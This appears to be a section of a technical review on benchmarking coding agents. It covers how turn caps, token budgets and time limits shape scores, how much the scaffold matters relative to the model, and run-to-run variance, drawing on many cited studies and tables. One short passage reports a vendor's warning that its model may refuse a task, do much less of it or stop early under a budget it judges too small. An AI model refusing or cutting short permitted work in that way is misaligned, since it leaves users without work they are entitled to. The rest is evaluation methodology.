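Gao and Peng did not test a group of agents under a real cap without reminders. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) included this comparison group in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* and added a placebo. Their main experiment used 136 short Python functions with known bugs, four runs per task in each condition, and a small open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B. The cap was about 1,500 tokens, enough for roughly two attempts at a fix.

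| Condition | Solved |
|---|---|
| No cap | 73.5% |
| Cap stated but not enforced | 76.5% |
| Cap enforced, agent not told | 53.5% |
| Cap enforced, agent given an irrelevant sentence | 60.7% |
| Cap enforced, agent told the budget | 57.9% |

Enforcing the cap lowered the score by 20 points. Telling the agent about the cap raised the score by 4.4 points compared with saying nothing about it, but an irrelevant sentence about the task being part of a batch raised it by 7.2. The information about the budget therefore gave no benefit beyond that of the irrelevant sentence. A running countdown also did no better than a neutral message repeated every turn.

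The same experiment shows how much money can go to runs that fail. Without the cap, 136 of the 544 runs continued until they hit a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens. All of them failed, and they used nearly all of the tokens in that condition. The cap cut the number of tokens per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179.

These results don't refute Gao and Peng, because the tasks gave the agent little to plan. In each turn, the model submitted a complete program and learned how many hidden tests it passed. It had no repository to explore and no unfinished work to hand in before time ran out. On a real repository, an agent can use up its whole allowance exploring. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) reports that agents running in mini-SWE-agent with a 120-command limit tended to do this and submit nothing, until the scaffold began to show how many commands they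 had used. However, some of the benefit in Gao and Peng's study could have come from adding any message at all, which they could have tested by replacing the countdown with a neutral line.

A stated limit can also do harm. Anthropic warns that Claude may refuse a task, do much less of it or stop early if its token budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding. It recommends measuring token use without a budget, then setting the first budget at the 99th percentile of that use, which is much looser than the caps Gao and Peng tried.

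The most recent evidence concerns time limits. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, ran late-2026 models, including OpenAI's Astra and Sol, on the same 26 tasks under several time limits, with four runs per task under each limit. The settings differed only in the limit and in the instructions, which told the agent how long it had. Both the hours that agents worked and their scores depended on the limit. Cut-off runs can't fully explain this, at least at the normal limit, where only 7% of runs reached the end without submitting and most agents stopped well before it. Because the agents were always told the limit, the experiment doesn't show how the same models would behave under a limit they couldn't see.

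### When the score stops rising

An evaluator can look for the point where extra turns stop helping by testing an agent under a series of increasing turn caps. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *FeatureBench* with OpenHands and two models. Each FeatureBench task requires a whole feature and has dozens of fail-to-pass tests, so it shows partial progress well. The experiment used a subset of 30 tasks, so each was worth 3.3 percentage points.

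| Model | Turn cap | Tasks resolved | Resolved rate | Test pass share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (low reasoning) | 50 | 2 of 30 | 6.7% | 22.9% |
| | 100 | 2 of 30 | 6.7% | 43.8% |
| | 500 | 3 of 30 | 10.0% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 50 | 1 of 30 | 3.3% | 28.9% |
| | 100 | 1 of 30 | 3.3% | 30.4% |
| | 500 | 2 of 30 | 6.7% | 38.3% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that both models improve notably between 50 and 100 turns and only marginally after that. Their table supports this for one of its four series, Gemini's test pass share, which rose by 20.9 points and then by 1.3. Qwen's rose by 1.5 points and then by 7.9, so most of its gain came after turn 100. Neither model resolved more tasks with 100 turns than with 50, and each resolved one more with 500 turns.

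One extra task could easily be luck. The share of tests passed is more informative here, because it shows that Gemini wrote much more working code between turns 50 and 100. The resolved rate doesn't reflect this progress because Gemini didn't complete another feature. The table doesn't show that 100 turns are enough for either model.

*Devstral* (Rozière, Neubig and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, which tested a small coding model from Mistral AI on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, again with OpenHands. The model resolved 36.8% of the tasks with a cap of 30 turns and 46.8% with a cap of either 50 or 100. For this model, a 30-turn cap lowered the score by ten points, but allowing more than 50 turns seems to have been unnecessary.

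The levelling-off point can move when something else about the agent changes. In *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, Shepard and Albrecht (2026) ran another small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on the same 500 tasks under four caps. The agent got either no guidance, a short file that explained the repository's code structure and gave general advice, or a file that the researchers had improved by testing it on invented bugs.

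| Guidance | 25 turns | 50 turns | 100 turns | 200 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 27.6% | 23.6% | 25.5% |
| Basic file | 21.8% | 29.8% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
| Improved file | 24.2% | 23.4% | 30.8% | 33.0% |

Without guidance, the agent used 2.3 times as many tokens at 200 turns as at 25 and solved no more tasks. With the improved guidance file, its score rose by almost nine points over the same range. An evaluator who tested only at 25 turns would conclude that guidance makes no difference. The basic file scored higher than the improved one at 50 turns but lower at 200. Shepard and Albrecht attribute this to the improved file's instructions to reproduce and trace each bug before fixing it, which the agent couldn't complete in 50 turns.

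The figures for 200 turns are averages over four runs, and the others come from single runs. The agent had access to only about 16,000 tokens of its history, which may be one reason the extra turns helped so little without guidance.

### Extra attempts

A cap applies to each attempt, and some evaluators allow several attempts per task. Devstral scored 46.8% with up to three. An attempt ended when the agent called the finish tool or ran out of turns. Rozière and colleagues ran the first attempt at temperature 0 and later ones at 0.1, and preferred later solutions when choosing which to grade.

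| Attempt | Tasks run | Resolved so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 43.0% |
| 2 | 191 | 45.8% |
| 3 | 121 | 46.8% |

Of the 191 tasks that went to a second attempt, only about 38 had ended with an empty patch. Presumably the rest had produced some code without calling the finish tool. The two extra rounds added 19 solved tasks in total.

The retry procedure raised the score by 3.8 points. Averaging many runs of every task would have left it near 43%, so the procedure isn't equivalent to averaging, although Rozière and colleagues present it as a cheap substitute. The score with retries falls between the model's pass@1 and pass@3. In a separate experiment without retries, pass@1 was about 43% and pass@3 was 58.8% at temperature 0.1. Pass@3 is higher because it counts a task as solved if any of three patches is correct. The retry procedure doesn't depend on knowing whether the first patch was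 correct, so a user could apply it too.

Gao and Peng's study also has a retry rule. They call their measure pass@1, but allowed the agent up to three attempts to produce a patch. Their turn counts suggest that runs that hit the cap were not retried, though the totals may leave retries out. Under Gemini's 19-turn cap, three full attempts at each of the 63 tasks without a patch would have taken about 3,600 turns, but the reported total for all 100 tasks is 1,749. If capped runs were retried, the reminded agents had up to three chances at 44 turns, while the uncapped runs nominally had one.

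The reason for a retry matters more than the number allowed. Arjmandi repeated runs up to twice, but only after failures such as a server crash or an exhausted account, which give no information about the agent. Repeating a run because the agent ran out of turns effectively raises the turn limit, since three attempts at 30 turns can use 90. Models that often fail to finish benefit most from such a rule, so the rule can also change how two models compare.

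### Runs that the clock cuts off

Arjmandi tested six combinations of model and scaffold, mostly on tasks from private company repositories, and limited every run to 20 minutes. The original plan was to count a run that hit the limit as a failure, but the grader instead tested whatever patch existed at that moment. Of the 81 graded runs that hit the limit, 22 had a patch that passed.

Whether a timed-out run can still count as a pass affects one comparison between scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.8 ran on the same 80 tasks, twice each, in Anthropic's agent kit and in an independent scaffold called deepagents. The agent was slower in deepagents, where it hit the time limit in 32 of 160 runs, compared with one in Anthropic's kit. In 11 of those 32 runs, it had already produced a passing patch.

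| Rule for runs that hit the time limit | Anthropic's kit | deepagents |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the patch that exists | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Count the run as a failure | 48.8% | 43.1% |

Arjmandi reports the first row, and subtracting the 11 rescued runs gives the second. The scaffolds score almost the same under one rule, but Anthropic's leads by almost six points under the other. Even that gap is within the study's margin of error, though leaderboards often rank systems on smaller differences.

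Benchmark studies differ in how they score runs that reach the time limit. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) allows 50 minutes per task and grades the patch that exists at the deadline. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) also grades timed-out runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and 11.8% of those runs pass. In contrast, *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues, 2026) gave models two hours per SWE-bench Verified task and counted anything longer as unresolved.

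The better rule depends on the purpose of the test. A developer who checks on an agent after 20 minutes can use a correct patch even if the agent hasn't marked it as finished. Someone who wants the agent to work unattended also needs it to stop at the right time. Testers can report both scores from the same runs at no extra cost.

Under a time limit, the score also depends on the speed of the machines that serve the model. In the two-hour tests, commands and other tools took less than 5% of the time, and almost all the rest was spent waiting for the model. The larger of the two main models, GLM-4.7, averaged 41.6 minutes per task on the researchers' own servers. A 50-minute limit would presumably have stopped many of its runs, and fewer on faster hardware. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) notes that slow responses and repeated requests use up an agent's time in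 the same way. Turn caps avoid this problem, but they count a turn that runs one short command the same as a turn that runs ten.

### How to tell whether a cap matters

A cap is binding if raising it would change the score. An evaluator can start to check this by counting how many failed runs hit the cap. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), 79% of unresolved runs reached the 90-minute limit, so the scores may reflect speed as much as ability. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), only 3.8% of runs reached the five-hour limit. Those runs averaged 20.7 out of 100, compared with 33.2 for the others. If more time had brought them up to 33.2, the overall average would have risen by about half a point.

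When the agent doesn't know about the cap, the share of runs that hit it also limits how much removing the cap can raise the score. If 5% of runs hit the cap, removing it can add at most about five points, apart from ordinary variation between runs. This limit doesn't apply when agents know about the cap, because they may rush and submit worse work before they reach it. GPT 4.1 left only three tasks without a patch under its 66-turn cap, yet solved five fewer tasks than it did with no cap. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it shows why counting stopped runs isn't enough to measure a cap's effect.

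A high share of runs stopped by the cap doesn't prove that the cap lowers the score, because those runs might all have failed anyway. The evaluator also has to raise the cap and see whether the score changes.

| Agent | Cap | Runs that hit it | Score under the cap | Score with more room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nabi and colleagues, agent not told | About 1,500 tokens | 47% | 53.5% | 73.5% with no cap |
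| Shepard and Albrecht, no guidance | 25 turns | 44–68% (range over all three versions) | 24.4% | 25.5% at 200 turns |

About half of the runs hit the cap in both cases. Removing it raised the score by 20 points in one case and barely changed it in the other.

If the agent can't see the cap, the evaluator can run every task once with a generous limit, save the patch after each turn, and grade the saved patches. This shows what the score would have been at every lower cap, under either rule for unfinished work. Gao and Peng's calculation on paper was a rougher version of this, since it used only the final patches. If the agent can see the cap, the evaluator has to rerun every task at each cap, because every run might go differently.

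A few tasks can account for most of a change in the average score. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports that removing the time and memory limits from Terminal-Bench 2 raised pass@1 by 5 to 10 points. Most of the increase came from a few tasks that repeatedly timed out under the limits and that the agents solved reliably without them. Longer limits on those tasks would have recovered most of the points lost to the limits.

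Evaluators also need to repeat the check for each model. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), time limits stopped 12.6% of a large model's runs on one set of tasks and 0.3% of a much smaller model's. An evaluator who checked only the small model would have concluded that time didn't matter.

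## How much of the score comes from the scaffold

A scaffold includes more than turn caps and time limits, and the published evidence conflicts on how much the whole scaffold affects the score. On the SWE-bench leaderboard, the same model often scores 15 points higher in one scaffold than in another. When researchers run one model in several scaffolds themselves, on the same tasks, the difference is usually only a point or two.

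### One model, many leaderboard entries

SWE-bench's maintainers publish task-by-task results for every leaderboard entry. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, used these records to compare entries that share a model. They had to match many of the names by hand. Only 61 of the 134 entries on SWE-bench Verified named a single identifiable model, so the researchers could not use the rest.

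For models tested in two or more scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 63.4% across nine scaffolds, a gap of 29.8 points, and Claude 4 Sonnet's scores differed by 19.8 points across eight. When the scaffold stayed the same and the model changed, the median gap was 12.0 points, so on this evidence the scaffold matters about as much as the model. The top thirty entries span 8.8 points, less than either median gap.

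The best scaffold also depended on the model. An agent from the software company EPAM beat two others, Agentless and AutoCodeRover, when all three used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With GPT-4o, EPAM's agent scored 26%, while the other two scored 38% to 39%.

Teams choose their model and scaffold together and put different amounts of work into each entry, so Liu and colleagues don't claim that the scaffolds caused these gaps. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, tried to separate the two with a statistical model of the same leaderboard. The chance $p$ that an entry solves a task depends on four numbers:

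$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = m + s + d - b$$

Here $m$ is the language model's ability, $s$ is the scaffold's contribution, $d$ is the effect specific to that pairing of model and scaffold, and $b$ is the task's difficulty. The spread of $m$, $s$ and $d$ across entries shows how much of the difference in ability comes from each.

| Leaderboard entries | Model | Scaffold | Particular pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
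| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, the 35 where models and scaffolds overlap | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of its 111 models appear in only one scaffold. For those models, the data can't separate the model's effect on the score from the scaffold's, so the split depends mostly on the statistical model's assumptions. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on entries whose models had run in several scaffolds and whose scaffolds had run several models. The scaffold's share fell to 14%, but with only ten models and ten scaffolds, it could be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

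The scaffold can account for a small share of the variation in scores and still have a large effect, because the models in those 35 entries differ so much. By Bulut's estimates, replacing an average scaffold with one that is one standard deviation better would raise the chance of solving a task from 50% to about 72%. The same calculation for Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives 62%.

### What controlled comparisons find

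Several teams have run the same models in different scaffolds on the same tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports the largest such test, with three open-weight models on 642 tasks. The scaffolds were mini-SWE-agent and two open-source alternatives, Pi and OpenCode, which have separate tools for reading, searching and editing files.

Arjmandi compared the vendors' own scaffolds with deepagents, a neutral scaffold, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In *SWE-Serve*, Williams, Farris and colleagues (2026) built 53 tasks from recent changes to SGLang, a program that serves language models to users. They ran two leading models in mini-SWE-agent and in the makers' own products. *BC-Bench* (2026) compares Claude Code with GitHub Copilot on 101 bugs in code written in a specialized language for business software. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in Goose, OpenCode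 and OpenHands on 50 command-line tasks rather than repository issues.

| Study | Tasks × runs | Model | Score in each scaffold | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 642 × 1 | GLM-5.3 | mini-SWE-agent 95.6%, Pi 96.6%, OpenCode 96.4% | 0.9 |
| | | Kimi K3 | mini-SWE-agent 97.5%, Pi 96.0%, OpenCode 97.7% | 1.7 |
| | | Inkling | mini-SWE-agent 89.9%, Pi 84.1%, OpenCode 91.6% | 7.5 |
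| Arjmandi | 80 × 2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's kit 48.8%, deepagents 50.0% | 1.3 |
| | | GPT-5.5 | Codex 55.6%, deepagents 54.4% | 1.3 |
| Williams and colleagues | 53 × 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | mini-SWE-agent 75.5%, Codex 73.6% | 1.9 |
| | | Claude Opus 5 | mini-SWE-agent 75.5%, Claude Code 69.8% | 5.7 |
| BC-Bench | 101 × 5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code 57.4%, Copilot 58.4% | 1.0 |
| | | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code 68.5%, Copilot 65.1% | 3.4 |
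| Vats and Golev | 50 × 1 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Goose 48%, OpenCode 50%, OpenHands 50% | 2 |
| | | MiniMax M2.5 | Goose 38%, OpenCode 46%, OpenHands 46% | 8 |

The median of these eleven gaps is 1.9 points, compared with 15.6 on the leaderboard. Most of them could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5's gap of 5.7 points is a difference of nine runs out of 159, and Arjmandi's results for Claude Opus 4.8 are compatible with Anthropic's scaffold scoring anywhere from 10 points lower to 7.5 points higher. Inkling's lower score in Pi is the clear exception, since it solved 66 tasks only in OpenCode and 18 only in Pi.

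*SWE-Bench Pro V2* also divides up the variation in whether a run passed or failed. The task accounts for 32% of it, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%, while 65% is left over as variation between runs. The model and scaffold shares are both small because the calculation is about single runs, and a single run depends mostly on the task and on luck. The scaffold's 0.3% corresponds to a three-point difference in score between the best and worst scaffold, averaged over the three models. Excluding the task and the leftover variation, the model accounts for about 80% of the rest, the scaffold for 9% and the pairing of model and scaffold for 11%. These shares are close to Bulut's figures for the overlapping leaderboard entries.

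For *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), researchers at Shandong University reran unchanged setups to measure how much results vary between identical runs, a baseline that many comparisons lack. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, describes the main experiment, which used Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Five models attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and two of them also attempted 447 others. In the median comparison, switching scaffolds changed the pass-or-fail result on 13% of the hard tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold.

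On the 447 tasks, Claude Code and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent scored within two points of each other. The sample was large enough to rule out a difference of more than five points.

The Shandong team got similar results on other kinds of work. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed between 348 and 355 of 400 spreadsheet tasks in every run, whichever of the three scaffolds it used. On the hard coding tasks, DeepSeek's own scaffold did no better than the others when paired with a DeepSeek model.

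### When a scaffold loses points

When a controlled comparison shows a clear difference, one scaffold has usually done worse than the rest, sometimes for a specific reason. In the Shandong study, OpenCode trailed by up to nine points on the 447 tasks. With Qwen3.8-27B, about half of the deficit occurred in runs where the model reached a limit of 32,000 output tokens mid-turn, often before it had written any code. The model reached the same limit in Claude Code, but was prompted to continue. The older OpenHands similarly lost points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it did not support extended thinking.

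Weaker models seem more likely to do worse in a richer scaffold. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tests four models on series of requests on one repository, using mini-SWE-agent and three richer scaffolds. GLM-5.3-Flash's completion rate for these series was 29 percentage points lower in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent, and it broke existing features more often in all three richer scaffolds. The other three models stayed within five points of their mini-SWE-agent scores in Codex and OpenHands. None of the four did better in any richer scaffold than in mini-SWE-agent.

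The small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did about as well in Claude Code as in mini-SWE-agent, so model size alone can't explain the differences between scaffolds. It is still unclear why Inkling had trouble with Pi.

### An experiment with large effects

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the scaffold often matters more than the model on long tasks when the models have similar ability. They tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per task and a cap of 50 turns.

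They built three scaffolds. The minimal one cannot shorten the history, retry failed tool calls or check the agent's work. The improved one keeps only the relevant parts of the history and retries failed tool calls. The full one also checks every step, watches for repeated actions and can return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Gain from minimal to full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
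| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 8.5 |

Changing the model within one scaffold moved the score by only 2.5 to 5 points. Zhang and colleagues calculated the variance across scaffolds for each model and the variance across models for each scaffold. On average, the variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance across models.

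All three models gained substantially, so a scaffold can clearly matter. The ratio of 7.8 is less informative because it depends heavily on what the researchers chose to compare. They picked three models that were close together on a leaderboard and designed three scaffolds to differ in the features they expected to be important. Applying the same formula to the scores in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* gives a ratio of about 0.2, so the model mattered far more there. That ratio rises to about 0.8 without Inkling, by far the weakest of the three models.

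The minimal scaffold's poor result is still odd. Its design resembles that of mini-SWE-agent, which also keeps the full history and has no checking step, yet performs about as well as Claude Code. The turn cap may partly explain the result. In the Shandong study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 141 model calls per run in mini-SWE-agent, so a cap of 50 would probably have stopped many of its runs. A scaffold that helps a model finish in fewer turns could therefore improve the score a lot under such a cap, even if it made no difference without one. Zhang and colleagues could check this by repeating the experiment with a cap of 200.

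### Why the leaderboard gaps are wider

The contrast is partly due to the number of scaffolds compared, because the gap between best and worst tends to grow as more are included. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nine scaffolds, while the controlled studies used two or three. If its scores followed a bell curve, three scaffolds picked at random would show an average gap of about 17 points instead of 29.8. That is still more than double the largest gap in the controlled comparisons above.

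Leaderboard entries with the same scaffold and model names can also differ in other ways. EPAM submitted three such entries, which scored 39.6%, 55.4% and 62.8%, a range of 23 points. The company had presumably improved its agent between submissions, perhaps by tuning it to the benchmark. Across the five scaffold and model pairings with repeat submissions, the median gap was 5.4 points. The same model name can also refer to different versions. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and the second was much better at programming. Liu and colleagues found that entries give release dates inconsistently, so part of the 29.8 points may be due to the difference between the two versions.

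The effect of tuning a scaffold is hard to measure directly because teams don't publish the versions they tried and dropped. Model makers can tune their scaffolds to their own models as much as they like, and in the controlled studies this has given them no clear advantage. But companies tune their products for customers, while a research team that wants to climb a leaderboard can tune only for its 500 tasks.

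Some entries may also make several attempts at each task and submit the best. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), MiniMax M3 in OpenCode solved 62.8% of 45 SWE-bench tasks on an average run, but 82.2% at least once in four runs. A scaffold that always picked the right patch from the four runs would gain 19 points without making the model any better at a single attempt. Real selection methods gain much less. Devstral's retries, for example, captured only about a quarter of what perfect selection would have added.

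Liu and colleagues want the leaderboard to record the number of attempts in a standard form. Until it does, nobody can subtract the effect of extra attempts from the scores. Terminal-Bench 2.0 calls for five runs per task from every entry and keeps all the results. The scaffold accounts for only 8% of the differences in ability there. This fits the explanation, though the two leaderboards also differ in other ways.

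Many leaderboard entries use models from 2024, which may have needed more help from the scaffold. The gap between scaffolds shrank from 29.8 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 19.8 for Claude 4 Sonnet, with almost as many scaffolds compared. But 19.8 points is still large, and the three models that gained 8.5 to 13 points in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues all date from 2026. Older models can explain some of the difference between the leaderboard and the controlled studies, but the quality of the scaffolds must matter too. Some early leaderboard entries only retrieved relevant files and asked the model for a patch, with no loop, while the controlled studies mostly compare mature products that developers use every day.

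Very high scores leave little room for a scaffold to help. An improvement that takes a 50% chance of success to 62% takes a 95% chance to only about 97%. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solve at least 96% of the tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* in nearly every scaffold, so their small gaps are weak evidence. The benchmark has a harder set of 51 tasks, on which the gaps are wider for all three models:

| Model | Gap on all 642 tasks | Hard tasks solved in worst and best scaffold | Gap on the hard tasks |
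|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9 points | 43 and 44 of 51 | 2 points |
| Kimi K3 | 1.7 points | 41 and 45 of 51 | 8 points |
| Inkling | 7.5 points | 21 and 32 of 51 | 22 points |

Kimi K3's eight-point gap amounts to only four of the 51 tasks. High scores can't explain why the gaps were also mostly small in the other controlled studies, where agents solved between 38% and 76% of the tasks.

Finally, a scaffold might help on some tasks and hurt on others, so that the average barely moves. Arjmandi found what looks like a case of this. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse in Anthropic's kit than in deepagents on 61 repository tasks, by 37.7% to 46.7%. On 19 short programming-contest problems it did better, by 84.2% to 60.5%. The two differences nearly cancel:

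$$\tfrac{61}{80}\times(-9.0) + \tfrac{19}{80}\times 23.7 \approx -1.2$$

Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and GPT-5.5 showed no similar contrast, so the contrast may be due to chance, though one this strong would be unlikely if the split had been planned in advance. Vats and Golev report that OpenHands solved 69% of the tasks that called for a new program, while Goose and OpenCode solved 38%, but that is 11 of 16 runs against 6 of 16.

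The Shandong result counts against this explanation. If scaffolds had strong and opposite effects on different tasks, switching scaffolds should change more verdicts than rerunning the same one. It changed about the same number. Such hidden effects may exist for particular kinds of work, but they don't seem common among current scaffolds on SWE-bench tasks.

### What the scaffold does to the bill

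The scaffold affects cost more consistently than it affects the score. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, but GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in any scaffold. The Shandong researchers found that the same model's cost per task varied by up to a factor of three between scaffolds. Before the agent did anything, Claude Code sent the model 16,581 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, OpenCode sent 7,025 and mini-SWE-agent sent 829. The scaffold sends that text again on every turn.

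The cheapest scaffold depends on the model. GLM-5.3-Flash cost nearly twice as much in Claude Code as in mini-SWE-agent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost slightly less in Claude Code (14.6 cents a run, compared with 15.2 in mini-SWE-agent) because it needed 104 model calls instead of 141.

Vats and Golev report a much bigger difference. In their count, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although the two took similar numbers of turns. The Goose figure is hard to believe because it works out to about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen 3.6 Plus. That is less than mini-SWE-agent sends before starting work, and Goose also loads a list of files at the start. The reported total probably leaves out most of the history that Goose resends. Vats and Golev know that the scaffolds count tokens differently, but still consider the 40-fold ratio sound. They measured OpenCode and OpenHands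 in the same way, and the ratio between those two is between 1.4 and 1.8.

Arjmandi had to correct the first cost figures because the software had counted cached tokens twice for deepagents. After the correction, deepagents cost an estimated 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's kit, and 1.2 times as much as Codex. Token use was not recorded for some of the Claude runs, so it is uncertain whether deepagents or Anthropic's kit cost more.

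### One scaffold for every model, or a score for each pair

Testers who want to compare models can run them all in the same scaffold, as Epoch AI and the maintainers of SWE-bench do. Williams and colleagues used mini-SWE-agent for their main ranking and the model makers' own products only as a check. Some evidence suggests that one scaffold is enough to rank models. Bulut estimated the ability of 25 models from their Terminal-Bench results in many scaffolds other than Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference scaffold. Those estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the models' results in Terminus 2.

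The gap between two models can change with the scaffold. GLM-5.3 leads Inkling by 12.5 points in Pi but by only 4.8 in OpenCode. When models score close together, their order can change too. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 came first in the minimal scaffold, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one, though with two runs per task, some of that reordering is probably chance.

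The alternative is to score the model and scaffold as one system. Developers use the two together, and a team that has settled on Claude Code has little reason to care how a model does in mini-SWE-agent. Liu and colleagues advise companies to test models in the scaffold they will use. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports its main results this way, naming the model, its reasoning effort and the scaffold in every row. The drawback is that readers will compare the models anyway. Claude Opus 5 ran in Claude Code and Gemini 3.8 Flash in mini-SWE-agent, so their scores don't show how much of the gap is due to the model.

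In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) calculated how well existing tests support rankings of model–scaffold pairs and of models alone. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and is high when differences between scores would persist in a new test of the same kind. On nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing and other agent work, rankings of model–scaffold pairs scored between 0.935 and 0.994. Rankings of models alone scored between 0.148 and 0.841. Even adding infinitely many tasks of the same kind would raise the figures for models alone by at most 0.10, because the uncertainty comes from having tried so few scaffolds.

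These figures suggest that model rankings are much less stable across scaffolds than Bulut's correlation of 0.95 does, but the two studies cover very different sets of scaffolds. Each of the nine benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds, and some were poorly suited to the tasks. On a 50-task selection from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in SWE-agent, a scaffold built for such tasks, and 34% in a generalist scaffold. Only two of the 24 models in that benchmark's data ran in both scaffolds. The low figures are therefore a good reason to be cautious about ranking models from scattered results, but they don't show that a ranking in one good coding scaffold would change greatly in another.

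Zhang and colleagues accept either approach if testers publish the details of the scaffold. They propose a standard form, the Harness Card, whose seven parts cover details such as the scaffold's tools, how it handles the history, the limits on each run and any checks on the agent's work. To measure the scaffold's effect, they propose running at least two models in at least two scaffolds, with the same tasks and limits throughout. They argue against having everyone use the same scaffold, because any standard scaffold would suit some models better than others and companies that compete on their scaffolds are unlikely to adopt it.

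As a compromise, Bulut suggests that testers run every new model in one reference scaffold and a few strong models in every new scaffold. The extra runs needn't cover the whole benchmark. With 25 tasks chosen to suit the agent's level, Bulut could estimate its score on all 500 to within 3.2 points on average. A test that short could reveal a mismatch like the one between GLM-5.3-Flash and Codex, but measuring a difference of one or two points would still require hundreds of tasks and several runs of each.

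## How much scores move between identical runs and machines

Suppose an agent scores 74% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. That score depends partly on which tasks the benchmark includes, since the agent might do better or worse on another 500 of the same kind. It also depends on chance variation between runs and on the machine, which may stop a run that needs more memory than it allows. Averaging repeated runs reduces the effect of chance, but the effects of the tasks and the machine remain because both stay the same.

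### Ten runs of the same agent

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models in two scaffolds on all 500 tasks. They ran each combination on each task ten times at the model's recommended temperature and ten times at temperature 0, for a total of 60,000 runs. The scaffolds were nano-agent, their own minimal one, and R2E-Gym, in which DeepSWE, a version of Qwen3-32B, got its extra coding training.

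| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature: average score | Standard deviation (points) | Temperature 0: average score | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% | 0.7 | 16.4% | 1.2 |
| | R2E-Gym | 23.9% | 1.4 | 22.3% | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE | nano-agent | 31.4% | 1.0 | 20.4% | 1.0 |
| | R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 1.5 | 19.2% | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% | 1.1 | 63.8% | 1.6 |
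| | R2E-Gym | 34.9% | 1.5 | 35.4% | 1.7 |

The standard deviation is the typical distance between one run of the benchmark and the average. The best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the row and temperature. DeepSWE in R2E-Gym, for example, scored anywhere from 31.6% to 37.0%. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time, and by at least 3 points about one time in six. (Devstral-2's 29-point drop in R2E-Gym is far too large to be luck. R2E-Gym allowed 100 tool calls and nano-agent 500, which may be part of the reason.)

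Older evidence looked more reassuring. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of GPT-4 on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, with scores between 17.3% and 18.7% and a standard deviation of only 0.5 points. But the runs solved quite different tasks, since at least one of the six succeeded on 32.7% of them. The pass@k figures make it possible to calculate how much the score should vary. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$, the variance of a single result is $p(1-p)$, which is also the difference between pass@2 and pass@1:

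$$\left[1-(1-p)^2\right]-p = p(1-p)$$

SWE-agent's pass@2 was 23.9% and its pass@1 was 17.9%. The difference, about 0.06, is the average variance per task. Over 300 tasks, that gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.06/300}$, or 1.4 points, so the six scores were unusually close together by chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) recommends estimating the variation from task-level results because a handful of overall scores can be badly misleading.

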